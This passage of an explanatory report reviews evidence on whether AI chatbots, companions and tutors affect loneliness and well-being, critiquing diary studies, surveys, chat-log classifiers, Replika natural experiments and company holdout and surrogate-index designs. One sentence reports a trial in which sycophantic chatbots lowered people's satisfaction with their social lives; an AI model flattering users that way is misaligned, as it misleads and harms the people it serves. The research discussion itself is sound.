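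The researchers then estimated the association separately for each adolescent (*wᵢ* in the equation). After passively looking at other people's posts and messages, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% showed little or no difference. They found no such variation for active use, like posting or sending messages.

The percentages are imprecise because each adolescent gave only about 34 answers, and a correlation based on 34 answers has a typical chance error of about 0.17. Beyens and colleagues counted any correlation beyond 0.10 in either direction as an effect, so chance may have put quite a few adolescents in the wrong group. The correlations also don't show that phone use caused the difference in how adolescents felt. An adolescent who looks at her phone mostly on the sofa after school, for example, may feel better because school is over.

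Members of the same team later tested whether the differences last, following 297 adolescents for three weeks in late 2019 and again in June 2020 (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024, *Changing or stable?*). The effects estimated for each adolescent in the first period correlated only 0.05 to 0.25 with those in the second. A COVID-19 lockdown came between the two periods and may have changed what social media meant to them, and chance errors in the individual estimates could also have lowered the correlation. Either way, a school that identified the pupils who felt worse after using the homework app in November couldn't assume that the same pupils would feel worse in June.

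### Diary studies of AI

Few studies have applied these methods to AI, and most of those question participants only once a day. They also tend to measure outcomes close to the task.

*The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace* (Hai, Long and colleagues) collected 1,050 usable daily records from 229 service employees, an average of fewer than five each. Working with generative AI was associated with feeling more disconnected from the job, which was linked to cutting corners. In *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026), a 10-day diary study of 173 US employees, people with more AI-supported work on a given day were more likely to see it as a challenge, which was linked to more innovative work. They also saw it as a hindrance, which was linked to anxiety about being replaced.

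*Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* comes closest to measuring a spillover. Employees who used an AI tool often during the day learned more, but they also felt overloaded with information, which was associated with poorer recovery after work. The maker of a coding assistant wouldn't see this poorer recovery in its usage data. But the tool may not be the cause, since a hard day could lead someone both to use it more and to come home exhausted.

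Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, asked 260 Chinese design students about their AI use and their confidence in their design work on 14 teaching days. The students completed 98% of the entries. A student who used AI more than usual one day was slightly more confident the next (0.043 SD per SD of use, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.077). A student who was more confident than usual also used AI slightly more the next day (0.059 SD). Because each slightly predicted the other, a one-off survey that found confident students using more AI couldn't show which came first. Confidence is part of the sense of competence through which a tutor might affect a pupil's life, but it isn't the same as life satisfaction.

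In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults who already used role-play companion chatbots talked to one for about 10 minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. They rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. The 2,142 ratings are exactly what 102 people would give if nobody missed one, so the data may include only people who completed everything. Mood tended to rise within sessions. Symptoms of depression fell over the week in the two groups that started out most distressed, though people who join a study at a low point often improve anyway.

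The researchers warn in the abstract that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration, but their evidence for this is thin. One group of 12 anxious people reported worsening mood over the first six days. In another group of 10, depression rose again after the chats stopped. The reported p-value for this rise is 0.040, but the test statistic printed beside it, 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. Everyone used the chatbot, and the emoji prompts came only during chats, so the researchers couldn't compare participants' moods with those of non-users or with their own moods at other times of day.

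*Generative Confidants* (2026) describes a two-week diary that people filled in after getting emotional support from generative AI, followed by 24 interviews. The study is about trust, and it also has no diary entries from times without a chat.

None of these studies asked people at random moments how lonely they were and matched the answers to usage logs from a single-purpose product. The workplace and student diaries are more relevant to coding tools and tutors, but they don't show whether a homework app isolates the pupils who use it.

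### What can go wrong

People miss more prompts in some situations than in others, which can skew the results. Suppose a pupil spends half her time alone and answers 90% of prompts when alone but only 60% when with friends. She will appear to be alone 60% of the time. Adolescents in Achterberg (2026), *In the moment, out of reach?*, answered 78% of prompts on average, but 88% of the adolescents faced phone restrictions at school, where a homework app would most affect contact between classmates. Researchers could ask about school hours in the evening, using the day reconstruction method. Usage logs keep recording when a pupil ignores a prompt, so researchers can also check whether she misses more prompts while using the app.

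Sending fewer prompts reduces the burden on participants but can miss rare states. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) cites a study that sent 12 prompts a day for five days and still found high stress in only 2.9% of answers. Shortening the questionnaire does not reliably raise compliance, according to *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026), which points instead to work on choosing better moments for prompts, such as when a person switches from one activity to another.

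Asking people the same questions repeatedly can also change their answers. A pupil who has to report five times a day whether she is alone may start sitting with other people. In one wave of the phone-sensing study *EmoPhone* (2026), people also rated how they felt immediately after answering, which can detect a momentary effect of the questionnaire but not a change of habits. A better check is to send very few prompts to some randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest at the end. This matters because in the week-long companion experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell steadily in a control group that only rated it.

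Mood can affect whether people use a product, and adjusting for earlier mood only partly corrects for this. For example, a man might feel fine at 2 pm, quarrel with his brother at 4 pm, talk to a companion chatbot at 4.10 and report a bad mood at 5 pm. The data would include his moods and his chatbot use but not the quarrel. In a model like the one in the Facebook study, this would count as evidence against the chatbot, although he might have felt even worse without it. Shorter gaps between prompts and a question about recent events would help, but no questionnaire can cover everything that might lead someone to use a chatbot.

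The most serious gap for studying spillovers is slow effects. If the homework app made Ana, Beth and Cara 5 points lonelier over a year, all their ratings would go up by 5 points, and *W* would still be −2. Kirk and colleagues found a similar mismatch between timescales. Warmer chatbots improved mood after a chat but not emotional health after a month. Researchers can repeat a week of prompts every few months and add a full loneliness questionnaire each time. This would show the rise, but not whether the app had caused it.

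### Adding random assignment

Random assignment deals with the causal objection because it can't depend on a quarrel, a hard day at work or anything else in a person's life. Researchers can randomize by person or by day.

If a school gives the app to randomly chosen classes for a year and prompts pupils in all classes, the difference in average loneliness between classes with and without the app estimates the effect of having it, including any part that builds up slowly. Pupils' answers to the prompts also show when the difference appears and whom they were with. In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, the daily reports showed the extra social contact growing over the two weeks. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed people repeatedly during their randomised Replika trial and found a difference in how much people wanted company, but it was gone by the last day, so a single survey at the end would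 have missed it.

Randomising days rather than people answers a narrower question but needs fewer participants. Researchers could make an app unavailable to each pupil on a random half of days and compare her evenings with and without it. With 100 pupils over 14 days, they would have about 700 evenings of each kind. If a pupil's loneliness varies from evening to evening with an SD of 15 points, the study could reliably detect an average difference of about 2.2 points on the 100-point scale, provided the effect is similar for all pupils. But the weaknesses of short deactivation experiments, such as postponed tasks and friendships that don't revive in time, are worse when the break lasts one evening. Randomising days can therefore test whether the app causes the 2-point drop in the hour after use, but testing whether it causes the slower loss of friends requires randomising people or whole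 classes for months.

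## Surveys, chat logs and natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign past chatbot use, so to study years of it they have to compare people who chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot. If users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both.

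### Large one-off surveys

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), or about 0.16 SD. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than the same group, so the difference didn't grow with heavier use.

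These figures adjust for age, gender, education, income, race and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Adjusting for social media use as well made no difference, as expected, since it was uncorrelated with AI use in this survey. The researchers had no information on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and they say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

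Personal use was significantly associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. This is mildly reassuring for coding tools and tutors, but people choose what they use AI for, and someone who is off work with depression will mostly report personal use.

A Hong Kong survey gives a more favourable picture. In *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, Fong, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,800 people at randomly sampled addresses in early 2024, with a response rate of 55%. People who used generative AI for more than two hours a day were more satisfied with their lives than non-users, after adjustment for income, education, chronic illness and several other characteristics. The direct link between use and life satisfaction wasn't significant in a model that also included people's confidence in using AI. Fong and colleagues suggest that using AI builds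 competence, which makes life more satisfying. However, people rated their competence and their satisfaction on the same seven-point scale of agreement, so anyone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both.

The two surveys differ in country, year and outcome, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a company could cite the Hong Kong survey and the company's critics could cite the American one, even though neither shows how AI affects people.

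Surveys that separate different uses are more relevant to single-purpose products. Among the Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency*, overall use of generative AI was unrelated to symptoms of depression. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms (−0.089 on a standardised scale), while those who used it for programming (0.057) or writing (0.060) had slightly more. All eight uses together explained only about 2% of the variation in symptoms. Students who use AI for programming may also be taking harder courses, which could account for a difference this small.

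Adjusting for more variables can hide an effect of chatbot use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), the size of a person's social network and problematic use of the chatbot did. But if heavy use becomes problematic and problematic use makes people lonelier, a model that adjusts for problematic use hides this effect of heavy use on loneliness.

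### What logs can add

People can't always say how they use a product, so chat logs provide a check on their survey answers. The largest analysis of this kind is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them.

They wrote 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions telling a language model to look for one thing and answer yes, no or unsure. Five general classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. The other 20 look for details, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The system runs a detailed classifier only if a related general one returns yes, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations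 contain little emotion. It made about 36 million classifications in total, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations and treat the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgments of individual chats. A user's score on a classifier is the share of their conversations that it flags.

The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on any day joined a group of "power users", and a random sample of voice users served as a comparison. Both groups could answer 11 questions in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and 4,076 people did. OpenAI stored the answers under each person's internal user ID, so the researchers could compare them with how that person used ChatGPT. However, only about 400 respondents held more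 than 80% of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required. Among these, people who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but the survey was about people's view of ChatGPT and didn't measure loneliness.

Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 power users, most had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged by a typical classifier, if any. Only the top tenth had conversations flagged regularly, and a few people had more than half flagged. These power users were already some of the heaviest users of voice, and most classifiers were 3 to 10 times as likely to flag voice conversations as text ones. The top tenth of this group is therefore a tiny and unusual part of ChatGPT's users.

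Such concentration makes harm hard to detect in an average. If a product makes one user in ten 0.3 SD lonelier and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.03 SD. A study without starting scores would need about 17,400 people per group to detect that reliably. A company could instead study only its most emotional users, but it would again be unclear whether the product caused their loneliness. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, which accompanied the log analysis, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotion in their conversations, so at least part of the connection comes from loneliness affecting use.

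Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, but it grew for a minority. The researchers say they can't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or an event in the person's life caused the growth.

Classifiers of this kind would be of limited use to the maker of a homework app. When a pupil asks the app about an equation instead of asking a classmate, the log contains an ordinary question and does not show the conversation she might have had with the classmate.

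### Donated chats from Character.AI

Researchers outside a company can ask users to donate their chat histories. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities such as fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. 237 of them donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

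When they had to pick one main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% of users picked companionship. But 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" when describing the relationship in their own words, and users sought emotional or social support in about 80% of the donated sessions. So a product's official purpose, or even the purpose its users name, can be a poor guide to how they use it. It is less clear how common companionship was among donors. The paper reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but also that only 47.8% of those who hadn't chosen companionship as their main reason had one. Both figures could be right only if at least 86% of donors had chosen it.

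People whose main use was companionship had lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on a standardised scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. In the whole sample, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. The intensity questionnaire was adapted from one about Facebook and measures more than time spent. According to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, those who did well included people who felt proud of using the technology or found it meaningful. People who are already content with life may also answer questions about their chatbot use more positively.

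Stanford also reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a single survey can't establish this. Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main use, which fits the simpler explanation that isolated people turn to chatbots for company. Adjusting for the number of contacts doesn't rule that explanation out, because two people with three friends each may differ greatly in how lonely they are.

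### Asking the same people again

If loneliness at one survey predicts who uses a chatbot more at the next, or the reverse, the order of events provides a clue to the cause. A cross-lagged model tests both directions at once:

loneliness₂ = *a* × loneliness₁ + *b* × use₁ + other influences

use₂ = *c* × use₁ + *d* × loneliness₁ + other influences

The subscripts stand for the first and second surveys. Each equation includes the earlier value of its own outcome, so *b* shows whether people who used the product more were later lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict, and *d* shows whether lonelier people later used it more than their earlier use would predict.

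The model can still find effects that don't exist. Suppose the homework app has no influence on loneliness, and loneliness has none on use. Shy pupils are both lonelier and keener on the app, so the two scores correlate at 0.3 whenever anyone measures them. Each score correlates at 0.6 with itself from one survey to the next, and the rest is unrelated ups and downs. The model then gives

*b* = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.13

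and the same value for *d*. It would appear that the app makes pupils lonelier and that loneliness drives them to the app, in a vicious circle, when shyness is behind all of it. An effect of 0.13 SD is larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks.

With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own average, as in experience sampling. This removes the influence of lasting traits like shyness, but not of causes that change over time. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* measures one such cause, symptoms of depression, in all three of its surveys and adjusts for it each time. This helps if depression makes students both lonelier and more reliant on chatbots. But if chatbots make students depressed and depression makes them lonely, the adjustment removes part of the chatbots'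 effect on loneliness.

The gap between surveys matters too. If using a chatbot makes someone lonely for a week, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it.

### A year in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. At each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

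The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

| What came first | Single question on isolation | Broader measure of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling lonelier or less connected | More social chatbot use later | More social chatbot use later |
| More social chatbot use | More isolation later | No significant change later |

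The evidence in the first row fairly consistently supports the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on one question.

Answers to a single question contain more random error than scores from a longer questionnaire. A person might choose "often" one day and "sometimes" the next for no reason, and such errors partly cancel out over many questions. Random error usually hides effects, but it can also create false ones in a model that adjusts for earlier loneliness, because the adjustment is incomplete. Suppose that loneliness never changes, correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use and isn't affected by it. If 60% of the variation in answers to the single question reflects real differences between people, an ordinary cross-lagged model will show a false effect of use of about 0.10 SD. With a longer questionnaire where the figure is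 90%, the false effect is about 0.03 SD. A model that compares people with their own averages would avoid this problem.

The difference between the two measures could also be real. Someone can feel more isolated within months while still having the same friends, and Folk and Dunn describe their broader measure as more stable, so it may take longer than a year to change. In a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots similarly lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they spent with others. But Folk and Dunn tested two measures and found an effect on only one, and they call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A second study that names the single question in advance as its main outcome would be a much better test.

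Hedrih reports that the questionnaire also covered break-ups, house moves and other major events. Break-ups tended to be followed by less social connection, but not by more chatbot use. This makes it less likely that break-ups explain the whole pattern, though a questionnaire can't list everything that might make someone lonely.

The findings apply most directly to companion chatbots and advice apps. Asking an AI tutor about fractions wouldn't count as social use, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI tutors make pupils lonelier.

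### Following Character.AI users for a year

Largely the same team that collected the donated chats also ran a follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were using them more for companionship a year later (0.32 SD per SD) and telling them more about themselves (0.28 SD), even after adjustment for how much they did each at the start. This matters for products that aren't sold as companions, since people may come to use them for company without planning to.

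The evidence on well-being is weaker than the paper's title suggests. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). Zhang and colleagues did find a significant indirect association, also −0.03, by multiplying the link between early and later use by the link between later use and later well-being. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so someone who became depressed in the tenth month and then talked to a chatbot every night would add as much to the association as someone whose chatbot had made them depressed.

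The test of whether chatbots displace contact with people has the same weakness. The estimated links are:

- People who used chatbots one SD more intensively at follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person.
- People who spent one SD more time with others had well-being 0.14 to 0.15 SD higher.
- The indirect association, which is the product of the two, is about −0.02.

The researchers asked about time with other people only in the follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether someone spent less time with friends than before or had always been solitary. They also measured use, contact and well-being in the same sitting, so the data don't show which changed first. Suppose a nurse moves to night shifts, sees less of her friends, talks to a chatbot on her breaks and is less happy. In their model, she would count as a case of displacement. To check whether use changes first, then contact,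 then well-being, the researchers would need at least three surveys, each with all three measures. Even then, something else, such as the night shifts, could explain all three changes. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence because they chose at random who would stop using AI.

According to the abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the link with well-being. For intensity of use, though, the estimated part of the link that runs through contact is −0.02 and the rest is −0.06, so contact explains roughly a quarter of it. The −0.06 wasn't significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it is zero.

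Only 37% of the original participants came back. About 704 of the 743 who didn't had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, rather than refusing to take part. Even so, those who returned differed from those who didn't. Each extra standard deviation of well-being at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 27%, and each extra standard deviation of intensity lowered them by about 37%.

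To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and included a term based on it in their models. The correction is most convincing when it uses something that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. They used the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific. It predicts return very well, but someone who fills in paid surveys every evening may also see fewer friends, in which case the correction could introduce its own bias.

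### Before and after taking up Replika

A natural experiment replaces random assignment with an event that researchers didn't arrange, such as a product launch or a sudden change. It is most convincing when the people affected didn't choose the event or its timing.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly measures how one product, Replika, affects its users' well-being. The researchers studied Reddit posts by people who wrote about "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these people with others who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

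They first matched people on how often they posted, which words they used and how often they had shown signs of distress before. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. Then they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

The subtraction removes constant differences between the groups and changes that affect everyone, such as a gloomy winter. The researchers measured distress with classifiers trained on posts from forums such as those for lonely or depressed people. The table shows how much more the share of posts classified as distressed rose among Replika users than in the comparison group, in percentage points.

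| Signs of | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

The results agree across three different comparison groups and don't rely on people's memories. But they measure Replika's effect only if the posts of its users and of the comparison groups would have changed in parallel without it. Yuan and colleagues report checking this assumption, but earlier trends can't show what would have happened afterwards. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users interviewed often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a break-up. A man whose wife dies in March and who downloads Replika in April will write sadder posts over the following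 year, whether or not Replika helps him. The average of his posts over the 12 months before the download would barely reflect her death.

A user's first post may also come long after their first use of Replika. Someone may have talked to it contentedly for two years and joined the forum only when something went wrong. The study found its users through posts from January 2023 onwards, shortly before the company removed a feature that many users cared about, so some may have joined to complain or look for comfort.

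A change of topic could also explain some of the increase. People in a forum about relationships with chatbots write about closeness, being alone and missing someone. A classifier trained on the vocabulary of lonely people could flag these posts as lonely even if the writers felt no lonelier than before.

HIIT describes the work as one of the first long-term causal studies of AI companions, but also quotes co-author Talayeh Aledavood as saying "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us". Aledavood's statement fits the data better. The data show that people who start posting about Replika are often having a bad year, and harm from Replika is one possible reason.

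### When a company removes a feature

In early 2023, the company behind Replika stopped the chatbot from taking part in erotic role-play. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that users had no warning. Reverse causation is much less of a problem here because users didn't choose the change and their loneliness didn't cause it.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares posts in the Replika forum before and after the removal. Afterwards, users wrote more about mourning and mental health problems, expressed more anger and disgust at the company, and asked for refunds more often. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and calls this causal evidence. But the first paper states that the comparison can't establish causation. A follow-up experiment used a hypothetical update, so it tests how people expect to react.

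Attributing the rise to the removal assumes that nothing else relevant happened at the same time and that the same kinds of people kept posting at the same rate. The change was sudden, so another cause is unlikely. The second assumption is harder to defend, because upset people post more and satisfied people have little reason to post. If the few users who already wrote about their mental health had simply posted five times as often, the share would have gone from 0.13% to 0.65% without anyone else being in distress. Surveying the same users before and after would avoid this problem, but a researcher would have to start the survey before the company made the change.

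The distress was probably real for many people, and it shows that an update can hurt users who are attached to a product. It doesn't show whether Replika had been good or bad for them. People suffer when they lose something that made their lives better or something they have become dependent on, and the two reactions would look much the same in the first weeks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether they ended up more or less lonely than before the update.

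Model retirements and outages could provide similar tests for other products. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, its regular users lost a model they had chosen, while users of other models kept theirs. Surveying both groups before and after the retirement would allow a difference-in-differences comparison, assuming their loneliness would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison would measure the effect of losing one model while others remained available.

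Outages are closer to random, but they are usually too short to affect friendships. An outage of the homework app on a Tuesday evening might show whether pupils message each other when they can't use it. But even the timing of an outage may not be random. If the app fails because too many pupils are using it the night before an exam, they will be more anxious and more likely to message classmates than on an ordinary Tuesday.

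Gradual rollouts are more promising for measuring the slow effects of a single-purpose product. Suppose a school authority buys the homework app for all its schools, and over three years each school gets it when its old software contract expires. The expiry dates probably have nothing to do with how pupils' friendships are changing, so schools that have the app can be compared with those still waiting. Researchers used Facebook's gradual spread through American colleges in the same way. The comparison loses most of its value if head teachers who are worried about isolated pupils can ask for the app early or refuse it.

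## What a developer can measure itself

The company behind the homework app can choose at random which pupils get a feature, whereas outside researchers depend on software contracts expiring at times that happen to allow a comparison. The company also has the usage logs and can contact every user, so it could study slow effects on well-being better than almost anyone else. It could withhold a feature from some pupils for months, survey pupils about their lives, or use early measurements to predict later ones.

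### Keeping some users off a feature

Suppose the company builds a feature that starts a friendly chat whenever a pupil seems stuck. It launches the feature for everyone except a random holdout group, which goes without it for six months. The company surveys both groups about loneliness before the launch and again at the end, and compares all pupils by the group they were assigned to, including those who have deleted the app.

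To detect an effect of 0.10 SD reliably, the company needs about 800 pupils per group who answer both surveys, if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. If only a quarter of pupils answer both, it has to assign about 3,200 to each group. Assigning whole classes would prevent classmates in different groups from affecting each other's results. With 25 pupils to a class, a correlation of 0.05 between classmates and the same response rate, that would take about 160 classes per group. A company with 100,000 pupils could easily set aside that many for a comparison group.

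The larger burden is keeping two versions of the product running. Sigerson and colleagues list engineering work, maintenance and the loss from withholding an improvement. They report that platforms usually reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes. Still, at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

A feature rarely stays the same for six months. If the company rewrites the friendly chat twice, the holdout measures the combined effect of three versions, and the team may learn little about the current one. To measure the effect of the whole app, the company could instead ask a random half of new schools to start a year later, perhaps at a discount, though some would refuse.

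A holdout can also answer questions that nobody had in mind when it began. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers wanted to switch ads on and off at random for years to see how ads affect users' welfare, and found that Facebook's holdout group already amounted to such an experiment. A homework company that kept a holdout for business reasons could later add a loneliness survey, although it would have no loneliness scores from when the holdout began.

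### How Google measured a slow change in its users

Google used long experiments to study ads blindness, in which people who have seen many poor ads learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough. If one group sees more ads than the other, the difference in clicks combines the direct effect of the extra ads with the effect of what users have learned. The direct effect also drifts with the season and with other changes to the system, and even a small drift can hide the effect of learning.

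To solve this, they compared people who saw the same page but had different histories. After about three months, they showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference in how readily people clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

This comparison gives no result until the test is over, so the team added another. Each day they drew a new random set of users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had no history with them. Comparing the two groups day by day showed that people's habits changed quickly at first and then more slowly.

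This can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose a page with more ads gets 10% more clicks in the first week, but after three months people have become 15% less likely to click on any given ad. Total clicks are then 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of the old level, a loss of 6.5%. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), traced the learning to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that this was good for both users and the business.

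Google tracked users in its experiments by browser cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies dropped out of their group. An app with accounts avoids this problem. But Google measured clicks, which its servers record anyway, while the homework company would have to measure what happens outside its app. It could copy Google's design by switching off the chat feature, or the whole app, for everyone for a week and asking pupils whom they turned to for help. If pupils who had used the feature for six months asked fewer classmates than the holdout group did, they had probably lost the habit of asking them.

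### Asking users about their lives

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, to an interview about AI. Anthropic reports that 80,508 people took part, but these were people who wanted to talk about AI. For its Economic Index Survey, Anthropic (2026) used a better procedure, inviting a random sample of Claude users and linking about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. However, the survey was about work, not well-being, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks studied. That would exclude many of the people who had mostly or entirely stopped using the product.

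Even if a company invites users at random, the answers may be unrepresentative because some people ignore the invitation. Companies can partly correct for this with non-response weighting, which gives more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply. Suppose 20% of pupils use the homework app daily and average 20 on the UCLA loneliness scale, while the other 80% use it occasionally and average 17. The true average is 17.6. The company invites 1,000 pupils at random, and 40% of daily users but only 10% of occasional users reply. It gets 80 answers from each group, which average 18.5. Counting each daily user's answer 2.5 times and each occasional user's answer 10 times brings the average back to 17.6.

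The correction works here because the company's logs show how often each pupil uses the app. The company doesn't know who is lonely, so if lonely pupils in both groups tend to ignore the survey, the weighted average will still be too low. In a holdout experiment, the company should also contact both groups in the same way, for example by email through the school. A pop-up in the app, like the one Phang and colleagues used for their ChatGPT survey, would miss pupils who have stopped opening the app.

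The questionnaire should cover the pupil's life before it mentions the app. It could begin with a standard loneliness scale, then ask how many classmates she talked to about homework last week and how long she slept.

Paying 1,600 pupils $10 each to complete both surveys would cost $16,000. For many companies, privacy would be a harder problem than the cost. A pupil may reasonably wonder why a maths tutoring company is asking whether she has friends, and whether her teacher will see the answer. The company would need her consent, and her parents' if she is young. It should store the answers separately from her name and her chats, keep them away from the sales team and never report results for a single class. Telling pupils in advance that the study is about whether the app makes them lonely could influence their answers, so the company could describe it truthfully as a study of school life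 and explain the exact question afterwards.

### Predicting slow effects from early ones

Few teams will wait six months for every decision. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one, such as how satisfied pupils are with their sessions after a week. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues developed a way to combine several such measurements into one prediction, called a surrogate index. The company first uses data on past users to estimate

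*μ*(*s*, *x*) = average well-being after six months of users with early measurements *s* and starting characteristics *x*

It then runs a short experiment with the new feature and calculates *μ* for every pupil. The predicted long-run effect is the average *μ* in the group with the feature minus the average in the group without it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. Assignment in the short experiment must be as good as random. The relationship between early measurements and later well-being must be the same for past users as for those in the experiment. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture the feature's whole effect on later well-being. Once you know a pupil's early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing whether she had the feature must not help you predict her later well-being.

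Suppose the friendly chat raises session satisfaction by 0.3 SD. In past data, pupils whose satisfaction was 1 SD higher had well-being 0.2 SD higher six months later. The index therefore predicts a gain of

0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 SD

But pupils who chat with the app when they get stuck also talk less to their classmates, which lowers their well-being by 0.10 SD. Satisfaction with the sessions doesn't reflect this loss at all. The true effect is

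0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 SD

The company would launch a feature that makes its users slightly worse off. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The prediction would also look very precise. With 1,000 pupils per group, the margin of error on satisfaction is about 0.09 SD. Multiplying by 0.2 shrinks that to less than 0.02, so the company would report a gain of 0.04 to 0.08 SD. Measuring well-being directly after six months in the same number of pupils would give an interval of about −0.13 to 0.05. This interval is inconclusive, but it includes the true effect, which the surrogate's interval excludes. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the usual intervals can be falsely precise because they don't allow for the assumptions being wrong.

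The figure of 0.2 may be too high, because cheerful pupils may rate their sessions more generously and also be happier six months later, whatever the sessions were like. If only half of the link is causal, the benefit through satisfaction is 0.03 SD and the true total effect is −0.07. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make a prediction badly wrong even when the whole effect passes through the outcomes measured early. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora in which estimates of long-run effects from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

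The obvious fix is to add contact with classmates to the index. If the feature lowers contact by 0.4 SD and past data link 1 SD of contact to 0.25 SD of well-being, the index now includes the missing −0.10 SD and gives the right answer. However, someone at the company must suspect in advance that contact matters and must have asked past users about it. Contact may also have barely changed after a week.

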